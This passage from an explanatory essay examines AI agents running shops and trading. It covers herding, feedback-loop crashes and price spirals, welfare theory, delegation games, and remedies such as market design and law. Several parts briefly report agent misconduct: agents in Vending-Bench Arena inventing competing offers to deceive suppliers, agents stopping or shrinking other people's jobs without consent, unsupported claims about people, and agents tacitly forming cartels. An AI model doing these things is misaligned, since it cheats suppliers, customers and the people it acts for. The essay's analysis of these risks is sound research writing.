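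None of these experiments let agents choose stock or a location. Real shops also differ from the drivers in ways that should reduce herding. They rarely all decide at the same moment, so an agent can check what nearby shops sell before ordering. They also have different customers, budgets and instructions. Ballestero and colleagues found that models matched less often when each was given a different personal background. But differences help only if they affect the decision. The drivers had different travel histories and still made the same choice under the warning, and Haiku was given different numbers but did not use them.

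Crowding can also help shops, whereas every extra driver on a road slows the others down. A row of antique shops may attract customers who wouldn't travel to see just one. For everyday goods, the coffee example is probably closer to the truth.

The harm from a shared mistake depends on how quickly owners can reverse it. An agent that has stocked the wrong drink can order a different one next week, and the first shop to try a neglected product can earn a lot from it. But a lease may last for years, and if many agents recommend the same district in the same month, their owners may discover the crowding only after they have signed.

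## Can many automated sellers set off a sudden crash?

A price change can keep growing because each reaction to it may cause the next, whereas crowding into one product ends once all the agents have chosen it. If a share falls by 1% and some trading programs sell in response, their sales push the price down further, which triggers more sales. This is a feedback loop, in which automated reactions to a price change cause a further change in the same direction.

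How far the price falls depends on the strength of each reaction. Say that every fall of 1% triggers enough selling to cause a further fall of g%. The first fall of 1% leads to a second of g%, the second leads to a third of g²%, and so on. The total fall, in per cent, is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

| g | Total fall after a first fall of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
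| 1 | No limit |

Raising g from 0 to 0.5 adds one percentage point to the fall, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A market can therefore absorb small shocks for years while g slowly rises, then fall much further after a shock of the usual size.

Similar rules raise g because more programs react to the same fall. If one fund's selling pushes the price down by another 0.09%, ten funds with the same rule and the same shares will push it down by about 0.9%. Thin trading also raises g, since a sale moves the price more when few people are willing to buy. Speed matters because a slow fall gives bargain hunters time to buy.

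Borrowing can force a fund to sell during a fall in prices that it could otherwise wait out. For example, a fund might hold $50 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of borrowed money, under a lender's rule that its shares can be worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall 1%, the fund loses $0.5 million. It now has $9.5 million of its own, so it may hold only $47.5 million of shares. It still has $49.5 million, so it must sell $2 million worth while the price is falling.

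### Similar funds in August 2007

On Tuesday, August 7, 2007, several hedge funds with little connection to the troubled US mortgage market began losing money very fast. They used statistical models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to bet against. This should have protected them from general rises and falls in the market, and the market hardly moved on the first two days. The press later reported that some of the most consistently profitable funds of this kind lost 5% to 30% that month.

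*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggests that the losses began when the owner of one large portfolio sold it in a hurry, perhaps because mortgage-linked investments had lost value and lenders were demanding cash. Other funds used similar methods and held many of the same shares, so the sale caused them losses too. They had also borrowed heavily to maintain their returns as competition reduced the strategy's profits. On August 8 and 9 they cut their positions, which made the losses worse. Prices partly recovered on August 10, but the funds that had sold missed some of the recovery.

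Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best. The simulation reproduced that week's losses, but they called their conclusions tentative. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data and dated the first forced sales earlier, to the mornings of August 1 and August 6. They think that from August 8, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew some of their money, which would have made trading thinner just as the funds most needed buyers.

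Khandani and Lo thought the models had probably not stopped working. Each fund had a sensible reason to reduce its risk, and few people had realised how many others held the same shares. Owners of AI-run shops could be equally unaware of how many other shops use the same agent.

### Thirty-six minutes on May 6, 2010

The best-known crash in automated trading began at 2:32 p.m. New York time, when a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. According to that account, the company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

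That rule could create a feedback loop by itself. Fast traders bought contracts and resold them to each other within seconds, which raised the volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Such trading adds almost no new demand, but the 9% rule would require the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response.

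By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. But the prices of individual shares were still swinging sharply. Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. By 3:08 p.m. most prices had returned to normal.

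The regulators blamed the large sale, which came when traders were already nervous. Kirilenko and colleagues examined the records of every E-mini account and found that the fast traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. But the fast traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts.

Five years later, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to create the conditions for the crash. It alleged that his software placed very large sell orders a little above the market price, moved them whenever the price moved, and cancelled nearly all of them. To other traders, this would have looked like heavy selling. According to the complaint, these orders put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price for more than two hours on the day of the crash.

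In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They studied the full list of orders, millisecond by millisecond, and found that orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices, and that the regulators' original explanation fitted the data. They concede that they can't rule out a program that watched for distant orders and withdrew because of them, since nobody outside the trading firms knows how the programs worked.

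The crash may have had other causes. Aldrich and colleagues found that trade reports for a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash, and that the recovery began soon after the system labelled them as late. They could not tell whether the delays had frightened traders away or resulted from the rush. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that traders who normally keep prices in line between markets had stopped doing so, which left the large seller relying on buyers in a single market.

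These explanations are partly compatible, and the large sale is the best supported. But even researchers with a record of every order could not fully agree on the cause. If prices suddenly fell across a few hundred online shops, the evidence would be much worse.

### A biology book for $23.7 million

Retail prices can also rise out of control. In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rules behind them.

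Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, apparently to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so its price had to cover that purchase.

Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price. Together they multiplied the price in every round by

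0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684,

an increase of almost 27%. A rise of $1 in one round therefore caused a rise of about $1.27 in the next, so g was above 1 and the price had no limit.

| Rounds after Eisen worked out the pattern | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $3.5 million |
| 4 | $9.2 million |
| 8 | $23.7 million |

The calculated price after eight rounds is within $100 of the peak Eisen saw on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From there, the same rules would have raised bordeebook's price back to $23.7 million in about 51 days.

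Nobody had to pay these prices, because 15 used copies were on sale from $35.54. The spiral lasted as long as it did because the book hardly ever sold. With a popular product, both sellers would soon have noticed that they were losing customers.

If two sellers each set their price at 0.9983 times the other's, the price falls by 0.34% a round. It halves after 204 rounds, or 17 hours if each round takes five minutes. A minimum price in either program would stop the fall, just as a maximum would have stopped the rise.

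### A penny for almost everything

On Friday, December 12, 2014, between 7 and 8 p.m., many small businesses on Amazon's British site found they were selling their goods for a penny. All of them used the same repricer, RepricerExpress. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reports that the glitch affected more than 2,000 sellers and up to 75 million items.

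Martin Le Corre, who sold toys and games, learned of the 1p glitch when a competitor rang him. According to The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas*, he received 1,600 orders within the hour, and some customers bought 50 or 100 copies of an item. Amazon cancelled the vast majority of the affected orders across the site, but it had already marked more than £30,000 worth of his orders as dispatched. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that the video-game seller Go2Games shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59.

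Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which the software kept lowering its own customers' prices. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's website, also attributes the price falls to a rule that priced items slightly below competitors'. But two days after the event, Channel 4 News found that the cause was still unclear, and a loop of small cuts doesn't fit the speed of the price falls very well. A board game priced at £12.99 would need 1,298 one-penny cuts to reach 1p, or one every 2.8 seconds for an hour. Larger cuts would get there sooner, but they would be unlikely to bring thousands of different products down in the same hour.

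A single fault that sent out wrong prices for everything seems more likely. RepricerExpress told its customers that the problem lay in its software, and it repaired the damage by restoring the prices they had originally entered. If so, the crash didn't require one seller's price cut to cause another's. Every price would have collapsed even if g in the formula were zero, because the first shock hit all the sellers at once.

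One seller's price limit can stop a loop by keeping that seller from following its rival, which protects the rival as well. After a shared fault, a price limit can protect only the seller that set it, and only if the limit doesn't depend on the faulty software.

### Do language-model traders follow the crowd?

In an information cascade, traders put aside their own information and copy others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses an experiment on cascades that researchers first ran with finance professionals and later with language models.

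| | Finance professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own information | 46–51% of the time | 61–97% of the time |
| Decisions in a cascade | about 20% | 0–9% |

The models copied each other less than people did. But no experiment has yet tested whether they copy each other more when a market is under stress, which is when copying would do the most harm.

Agents that reason alike can also sell at the same moment without copying each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) finds that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The risk from this similarity doesn't average out as more agents join. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study in which ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally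 similar, the correlation between any two is about 0.68, and even a thousand of them would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

Experiments on whole markets have produced conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models traded an asset at close to its fundamental value, which is what its future payments are worth, and seldom produced the booms and busts that people do. The models' portfolios also ended up more similar than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that prices rose above the fundamental value and then fell back over 20 rounds of trading, whether one model ran all the traders or several competed. The two studies used different models and market designs, so it's unclear which explains the different results.

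Ordinary savers could also take part in a crash without trading themselves. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models millions of people who get investment advice from agents built on the same few AI models. The agents all check their clients' risk in the same way, so a fall in prices can lead many clients to sell together, which lowers prices further before the next check. This is a model of what could happen. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) calls crashes of this kind plausible but treats simulations as a source of hypotheses about them.

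### What financial authorities are watching

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In October 2025 it published advice on monitoring AI in finance that listed market correlations among the things to measure, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. In June 2026 it published a consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's warning that shared models and data, and reliance on a few suppliers, could make institutions behave alike and amplify herding in a downturn.

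The FSB has since finalised the 12 practices. The June version covered firms' governance, their management of AI systems, cyber risk and risk from outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. A bank can do most of these things on its own, but herding arises between banks, which could all follow good practices and still choose the same model.

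The FSB appears to see advanced AI's effect on cyber risk as a more urgent concern than AI traders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, gave that effect the most prominence in an August letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors, according to the FSB's summary (2026). He also warned that borrowed money in bond and share markets, together with high valuations and optimism about AI, could amplify a fall in prices. That scenario is similar to August 2007 and doesn't require any AI agent to trade.

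### Customers that jump together

Feedback can also start with the customers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) imagine a market such as energy or insurance in which a few sellers offer much the same service. Most customers leave the shopping to an agent. One seller cuts its price slightly, and the agents all switch to it. The seller responds to the rush by raising its price, so the agents all switch to the next seller, which then raises its price too.

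Whether such jumps die out or grow depends on how many customers respond to a small price difference. Suppose two online shops normally charge the same price and each have 100 customers a day. Each shop's agent sets the next day's price at the usual price plus half a cent for every customer over 100, or minus half a cent for every customer under 100. One morning, one shop happens to be 10 cents cheaper. The table shows the price gap each day. The two shops alternate as the cheaper one.

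| Day | 5 customers switch for every 10 cents | 20 customers switch for every 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 2 | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| 3 | 2.5 cents | 40 cents |
| 4 | 1.25 cents | 80 cents |
| 5 | 0.6 cents | 100 cents |

People who shop out of habit are like the customers in the first column, where the disturbance fades. Agents that compare every price are more like those in the second, where all 200 customers switch together from one shop to the other every day from the fourth day on.

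Nothing crashes here, because each jump reverses the one before and the average price stays the same. Sellers still suffer, because a shop stocked for 100 customers turns half the crowd away one day and has nobody to sell to the next. An agent that orders more after a busy day would make this worse.

Reid and colleagues present the case as hypothetical, and it leaves out some things that would calm a real market. Energy and insurance contracts often tie customers in for months, and a seller could learn to ignore a one-day rush. But the example requires only buyers that react alike and sellers that react to them, without borrowing or a financial market.

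### How much of this could happen to shops?

When the two kiosks give their best replies to each other, g is 0.25. If something makes both agents cut their prices by 1, each price falls by a total of 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, so the loop adds only a third to the original shock. The loop was even weaker for the GPT-4 agents that answered a rival's cut of 10 cents with a cut of 1 or 2 cents, because their g was between 0.1 and 0.2.

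A repricer that matches every cut in full has a g of 1, so the risk of a runaway price is greatest with simple rules that respond only to rivals' prices. An agent that also considers its costs and sales should reduce that risk, unless it leaves pricing to a repricer to save effort.

Forced selling is much rarer in retail than in finance. A shop may lose some customers to a rival's lower price, but that doesn't make a bank demand repayment the same afternoon. Shops do sometimes dump stock to raise cash, as some may have done in simulated price wars that ended in bankruptcy, but this usually takes days or weeks. Low prices also attract shoppers, who rarely put off buying cheap drinks for fear that they will be cheaper tomorrow, as investors often do with shares.

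Limited stock limits the losses from a pricing mistake. If a kiosk's agent mistakenly sells 60 drinks for a penny each, the owner loses roughly what they cost, or a little over three days' profit. The losses stop there because the refrigerator is empty. An online seller with a full warehouse can lose far more, especially when another company's system ships the goods automatically.

Shops most resemble financial markets when they share a software supplier. One fault or badly tested update could misprice the goods of every shop that rents the same agent, including shops that sell nothing in common and have never watched each other's prices. RepricerExpress caused this kind of mispricing in 2014 with a program that only changed prices. A supplier whose agents also order stock and pay bills could spread a mistake to wholesalers on the same day. Shopping agents might increase the losses, because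 they constantly compare offers and would probably find a penny price sooner than people did in 2014.

How quickly somebody notices then matters a great deal. The company in Business Insider's headline was at its Christmas party that Friday evening, but a seller who commented on ChannelX, a trade news site, happened to spot an order at the wrong price and set the available quantity of the affected items to zero.

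## If every agent serves its owner well, is the result good for everyone?

An agent that sells its owner's stock for a penny has failed its owner, but one that holds the price of a drink at 5.5 has done what its owner wanted, at its customers' expense. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, and social alignment if it takes account of everyone it affects. A street has per-owner alignment when every shop's agent has direct alignment.

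### What customers lose when owners gain

When both kiosks raise their price from 4 to 5.5, each owner's daily profit rises from 18 to 20.25, so together they gain 4.5. Customers lose in two ways. They still buy nine drinks a day and pay 1.5 more for each, which costs them 13.5. They also stop buying three drinks. Some of these were worth barely more than 4 to the buyer, who loses almost nothing by going without, and others were worth nearly 5.5. The average loss is 0.75 a drink, or 2.25 for the three. So customers lose

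13.5 + 2.25 = 15.75,

and the net loss is 15.75 − 4.5 = 11.25 a day.

A second calculation gives the same answer. The 13.5 only moves from customers to owners, so it doesn't change the total. The total falls because three drinks are no longer sold. They were worth 4.75 each on average and cost 1 each to supply, so the loss is 3 × 3.75 = 11.25.

| Per day | Both charge 2 | Both charge 4 | Both charge 5.5 |
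|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' profit before rent | 16 | 36 | 40.5 |
| What drinks are worth to customers, minus what they pay | 64 | 36 | 20.25 |
| Total | 80 | 72 | 60.75 |

A price war that ended at 2 would have the opposite effect. The owners would lose 20 a day, but customers would gain 28. The market as a whole would be better off, provided each kiosk could pay its rent out of 8 a day. So when an agent serves its owner better, the market can end up worse off, and vice versa.

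These totals count a unit of money the same whoever gets it. Korinek and Balwit describe other ways of adding up, including one that counts only the worst-off person. If the kiosk owners were poor and their customers rich, someone might reasonably give the owners' gains more weight, but those gains would need a weight of 3.5 for the rise to 5.5 to break even.

### The case for loyal agents

The first welfare theorem shows that people who look after only themselves can produce a good result under certain conditions. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists them. Everything people care about must have a market and a price. Every buyer and seller must take prices as given because nobody is big enough to move them. Nobody's choices can help or harm others except through those prices. If all this holds, and people always want a little more of something, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning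 no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

To prove this, suppose some other arrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, the person who gains must be getting things she couldn't afford, or she would have bought them already. Everyone else must be getting things worth at least what they spend now. The new arrangement would therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But firms already earn the most they can at these prices, so the economy can't produce anything worth more, and no such arrangement exists.

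The theorem assumes that the person who chooses is also the person who benefits. An AI agent chooses for its owner and may aim at something slightly different from what the owner wants. Perrier shows that the proof still holds if the owner bears the full cost of any difference. Per-owner alignment removes the difference, so it restores a condition that delegation to AI would otherwise break.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents could bring markets closer to the theorem's ideal because they can search and compare prices with little effort. But if shopping agents misjudge what their owners want, prices stop reflecting real wants, unless the market is large and the mistakes are independent, so that they cancel out. That is less likely on a street corner, which is a small market, or among copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

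A political argument for loyal agents is that they keep power dispersed. If every agent served one idea of the public good, whoever defined that idea would in effect run every shop. Korinek and Balwit argue that even a perfect altruist becomes a dictator as soon as its view of what society wants differs from what society does want. Separate ownership also limits the damage from mistakes, since one owner's bad idea ruins only one shop.

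Central control may not be the most efficient arrangement. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites a result on traffic by Geffner and colleagues. A planner that directed most of the cars could not both give each driver a good reason to take part and withstand competition, and the best overall result needed decentralised competition. The result is specific to the mathematics of that problem, but it shows that a central coordinator isn't automatically better.

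The argument about power works only while the owners and their agents are really separate. If most shops rent the same agent, its supplier has much of the influence that this separation was meant to prevent. Ownership could also become concentrated. Hadfield and Koh note that the difficulty of coordinating people has long limited the size of firms, and that AI agents may be much easier to coordinate. A single company that owned every kiosk on the street could lawfully charge 5.5, even if its agents were perfectly loyal.

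### Conditions that fail on a street corner

The welfare theorem assumes that sellers can't influence the price at all, whereas each kiosk chooses its own. Even when both kiosks charge 4, they miss some worthwhile sales. At a price of 1, customers would buy six more drinks a day, worth 2.5 each on average and costing 1 each to supply, so the market loses 9 a day compared with the ideal. At 5.5 it loses 20.25. No real kiosk could charge 1, because it would have nothing left for the rent, but the comparison shows that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover either price.

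An agent can serve its owner at the expense of others. Several agents in Vending-Bench Arena invented competing offers to get discounts from suppliers. Such lies cost suppliers and honest shops money, and market prices don't make the lying agent's owner cover those losses.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish such harm from the harm competition does to rivals. If one kiosk cuts its price from 5.5 to 4.375, its rival loses about 5 a day. Most societies accept such losses as long as the competition is lawful and customers benefit. An agent that tried to spare its rivals every loss would have to stop competing.

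Customers also can't always judge quality before they buy. Suppose a kiosk that charges 4 can switch to a drink that costs it 0.40 less but is worth 2 less to the customer. On the first day it sells six of them and earns 20.4 instead of 18, while customers lose 12. If one of the six never returns, the kiosk earns only 17 a day from then on. An agent with a long horizon therefore stocks the better drink, but one that sells to tourists who won't be back has no reason to. A longer horizon also makes it easier to hold the price at the higher level of 5.5, so customers may pay more for the better quality.

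### Loyalty and cooperation are separate

Agents can serve their owners perfectly and still get them a poor result. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) studied this mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each owner has one agent and only the agents act. The game can turn out badly because an agent fails its own owner (a control problem) or because the agents fail to work well together (a cooperation problem). Either problem can come from conflicting goals or a lack of ability, so they defined four measures, each from 0 to 1.

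| | Goals | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely the agent's preferences match its owner's | How much of the payoff within its reach the agent gets, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | How closely the agents' preferences match those of the group as a whole | How much of the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best total the agents close |

Sourbut and colleagues prove that these four measures can vary independently. Whatever values any three of them have, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value. A supplier that tests whether its agent is loyal and competent therefore can't tell from the result how well ten such agents will do together.

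In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road, and each car values the outcomes exactly as its passengers do. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a lone car and nothing if both take it. A loyal car takes the motorway because that is better whatever the other car does (3 instead of 2 if the other takes the motorway, 6 instead of 0 if it takes the beach road). Both cars therefore get 3, for a total of 6, although one car on each road would give a total of 8. The loss can be much worse than this. Sourbut and colleagues show that the only stable outcome for loyal, fully competent agents can be one that loses almost everything there was to lose.

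The kiosks fit the framework of a delegation game, which measures welfare as the owners' average payoff. Two agents that charge 4 score 0 for their ability to cooperate, and two that charge 5.5 score the maximum of 1. Customers have no agent in the game, so the calculation leaves them out. If it included them, a much lower price would give the highest total.

### One agent each, or one for everybody

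*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how much people lose when each has a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four environments where people need the same limited thing. In some runs a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others each person had their own agent, and in some of these the agents could message each other. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could send messages.

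| What people share | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

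In the fourth environment, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person made a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents. Without messages, separate agents almost never honoured it, and those sharing the computing budget reached only 7% of the best result. But at the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 did better without messages.

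The causes varied. With the computing budget, agents became passive as the group grew. Two thirds of Claude Sonnet 5 agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Groups where this happened usually scored higher than groups where it didn't, so a group can have a good total even when its agents treat individuals badly.

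At the clinic, part of the gap arose because the facts about a patient sometimes arrived in several calls to different agents. But in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed, some agent ended up with all the facts. Its agents mostly booked a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. When groups ordered food, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in view only about half to two thirds of the time when it paid. Another Claude model judged that Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of these runs, but nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

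Fairly simple changes helped a lot. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's, though the coordinator hadn't received those instructions. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, and groups of four and eight then beat the coordinator. For shared orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply retrying fixed 45.5%. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference.

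The study doesn't cleanly test what happens when every agent serves its owner well, because many of the agents failed their own users, as a Sonnet agent does when it never submits a job. But several of the successful fixes gave the agents an agreed order of importance among different people's wishes, which loyalty alone doesn't supply.

### When a coordinator is a cartel

*Worse Together* doesn't show that shops need a coordinator too. Its coordinator serves the people its decisions affect most, the researchers who want computing time and the patients who want appointments. A coordinator for two kiosks would serve the owners, not the customers who bear the consequences of its decisions.

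The kiosks can be scored in the same way, as a share of the best result for the owners. Separate agents that charge 4 reach 89%, and a coordinator that sets both prices at 5.5 reaches 100%. The coordinator is a success for its users, but it is also a cartel, and customers lose 15.75 a day.

Whether the result is good for everyone depends on whether the coordinator also serves the people who could lose. Rival shops can coordinate on some things without harming customers. If the kiosks shared a delivery van and each drink then cost them 0.70 instead of 1, competition would lower the price from 4 to 3.8, and each owner would earn about 19.2 a day instead of 18. This sharing is risky because an agent that plans both kiosks' deliveries has data on what each sells and needs only one more permission to set their prices.

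Anthropic compared single agents with teams of agents that shared a goal, in a simulated consultancy and software team. The teams found more effective but less ethical solutions, which suggests that working well as a team doesn't make agents considerate towards outsiders.

### How wide should the circle be?

Some researchers want to align groups or institutions as well as individual agents. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system that serves its organisation perfectly can still do harm if the organisation's goals conflict with other people's. They therefore want to align companies, markets and governments at the same time as the AI. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents can together produce inefficient, biased or unstable results even when each is competent at its own goals. They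 want researchers to study populations of agents directly.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, agrees that aligned agents can form a harmful group but doubts that aligning the group solves the problem, because an aligned group can still harm the people it deals with. The kiosks support this argument. If the owners' agents cooperate, customers lose. If the customers join the group, it might agree to squeeze the wholesaler. Larger groups also agree on less, as Korinek and Balwit observe, so a group large enough to include everyone it could harm may not be able to decide what it wants.

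Großmann also argues that alignment is not solvable, partly because no general procedure can check every AI system against every requirement. This matters less for shops, because he accepts that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions, and "don't discuss prices with rivals" is a very narrow goal. There are several proposals for what to add to loyalty, and they differ on whose interests an agent should consider besides its owner's.

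### Duties to people outside the business

A developer can build some concern for outsiders into the agent itself. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) favours good values and judgement over strict rules because rules can't cover every situation. A shop's agent will meet some that nobody wrote a rule for.

Owners have a reason to resist agents that give weight to customers' gains. Suppose one kiosk's agent values a gain of 1 to customers as much as 0.5 of profit. It charges about 2.96, and its ordinary rival responds by charging about 3.74. Compared with both charging 4, customers gain 8.7 a day, but the considerate agent's owner loses 2.7 and the rival's owner loses 3. The first owner can recover the money by renting a less considerate agent.

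It also matters a great deal whom the agent is considerate towards. An agent that valued the other owner's profit equally with its own owner's, and ignored the customers, would aim for 5.5. General goodwill towards the other agents on the street could easily lead to this, because the agent deals with them every day.

Narrow duties avoid most of these problems. Korinek and Balwit suggest that AI systems should follow the preferences on which society broadly agrees and leave the rest open. People disagree about the right price for a drink, but nearly everyone agrees that a shop shouldn't invent quotes or keep refunds it owes. An agent with only those duties can still compete hard, and its owner gives up much less than 2.7 a day. It's unclear whether developers can get agents to follow such duties reliably, since Claude Opus 5.5 turned down every chance to form a cartel in the Arena but still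 lied to suppliers.

### Markets built for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, would change the market and leave the agents loyal to their owners. They classify agent economies by whether they were designed or arose by accident, and by how open they are, meaning how freely events inside them can affect the human economy. They think we are heading for an accidental and very open one. A street of AI-run shops with human customers is about as open as an agent economy can be.

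One of their designs borrows from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone receives the same amount of a special currency, which their agents use to bid for things they share. Suppose a baker and a bookseller have 100 tokens each, and a wholesaler offers an early and a late delivery slot. The baker's agent pays 70 for the early slot. The bookseller's agent pays 10 for the late one and keeps 90 for something the bookseller needs more. By Dworkin's test, the result is fair if neither owner would swap their slot and remaining tokens for the other's.

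Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their proposal. A more capable agent may bid better with the same budget, and people without agents have no say. Another problem arises when the bidders are rival shops, because equal budgets divide things fairly among the owners but do nothing for customers. Good tools for identifying other agents and tracking their reputations could even help a cartel spot a member that cuts its price.

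The best reply is that markets always have rules, and if nobody designs them with the public in mind, the platform where the agents trade will set them for its own reasons. For example, Lee and colleagues say a platform could cap how many scarce appointments one user can take if well-funded users' agents keep grabbing them. A designer can also include customers from the start, which is easier on a new online platform than on a street where the shops already trade.

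### Let the agents bargain

If a drink costs a kiosk 1 to supply and is worth 3 to a passer-by, she won't buy it at 4, although a price of 2 would suit both sides. People would waste time haggling over every drink, but agents can do it in seconds. If customers' agents and kiosks' agents struck every worthwhile deal, the total gain would rise from 72 to 81 a day, recovering the 9 that the market loses even when both kiosks charge 4.

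Bargaining leaves open how the 81 is divided. Customers now get 36. If the kiosks' agents could work out what each drink was worth to each buyer and refused to undercut each other, the owners could take nearly all of it. That outcome would be Pareto efficient, but customers would be far worse off than they are today. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users, so a customer with a cheap, less capable agent has some reason to worry.

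Hadfield and Koh point out that deals might also fail. An owner can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than the owner is, and owners can make an AI agent as stubborn as they like. If the kiosk tells its agent never to accept less than 2.5 and the passer-by tells hers never to pay more than 2, there is no sale and a gain of 2 is lost, even though each side chose its instruction sensibly. Hadfield and Koh call the likely result a race to the bottom.

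Edelman and colleagues propose "win-win negotiation systems" that would represent what people value, and why, in more detail than a ranking of preferences. An agent that knew its owner wanted something cold, rather than one particular drink, could offer more deals. But Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the methods behind these systems are still mostly theoretical. Bargaining also protects only the participants, and two kiosks' agents that negotiate a "win-win" deal with each other have formed a cartel.

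### Leave it to the law

Societies already limit the harm that businesses do to others in serving their owners. They let shops pursue profit but forbid some methods, such as fraud and price-fixing. This approach keeps agents loyal to their owners and keeps the owners separate, and it leaves the difficult choices to a process that voters can influence. Korinek and Balwit treat laws as one of several tools for social alignment, along with social norms, markets and the design of the technology.

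Existing law has gaps when it comes to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh explain that courts seldom hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that an owner is usually liable only for what an agent had real or apparent authority to do. An instruction as broad as "make money" leaves unclear both what the owner could have foreseen or prevented and what the agent had authority to do. There is also no general system for identifying who is behind an agent. Anthropic adds that current institutions rely on oversight at human speed, which may stop being enough as agents deal mostly with each other.

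Some of these gaps should narrow by themselves. An owner who rents a model after newspapers have reported that it forms cartels can hardly claim that the model's next cartel was unforeseeable. Legislators can also write new liability rules. The other proposals depend on law anyway, since somebody has to decide which duties an agent owes and enforce a platform's promises. Tacit collusion is harder to address, because two kiosks that hold their price at 5.5 by watching each other have made no agreement for a court to punish.

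## What could owners, marketplaces and governments change?

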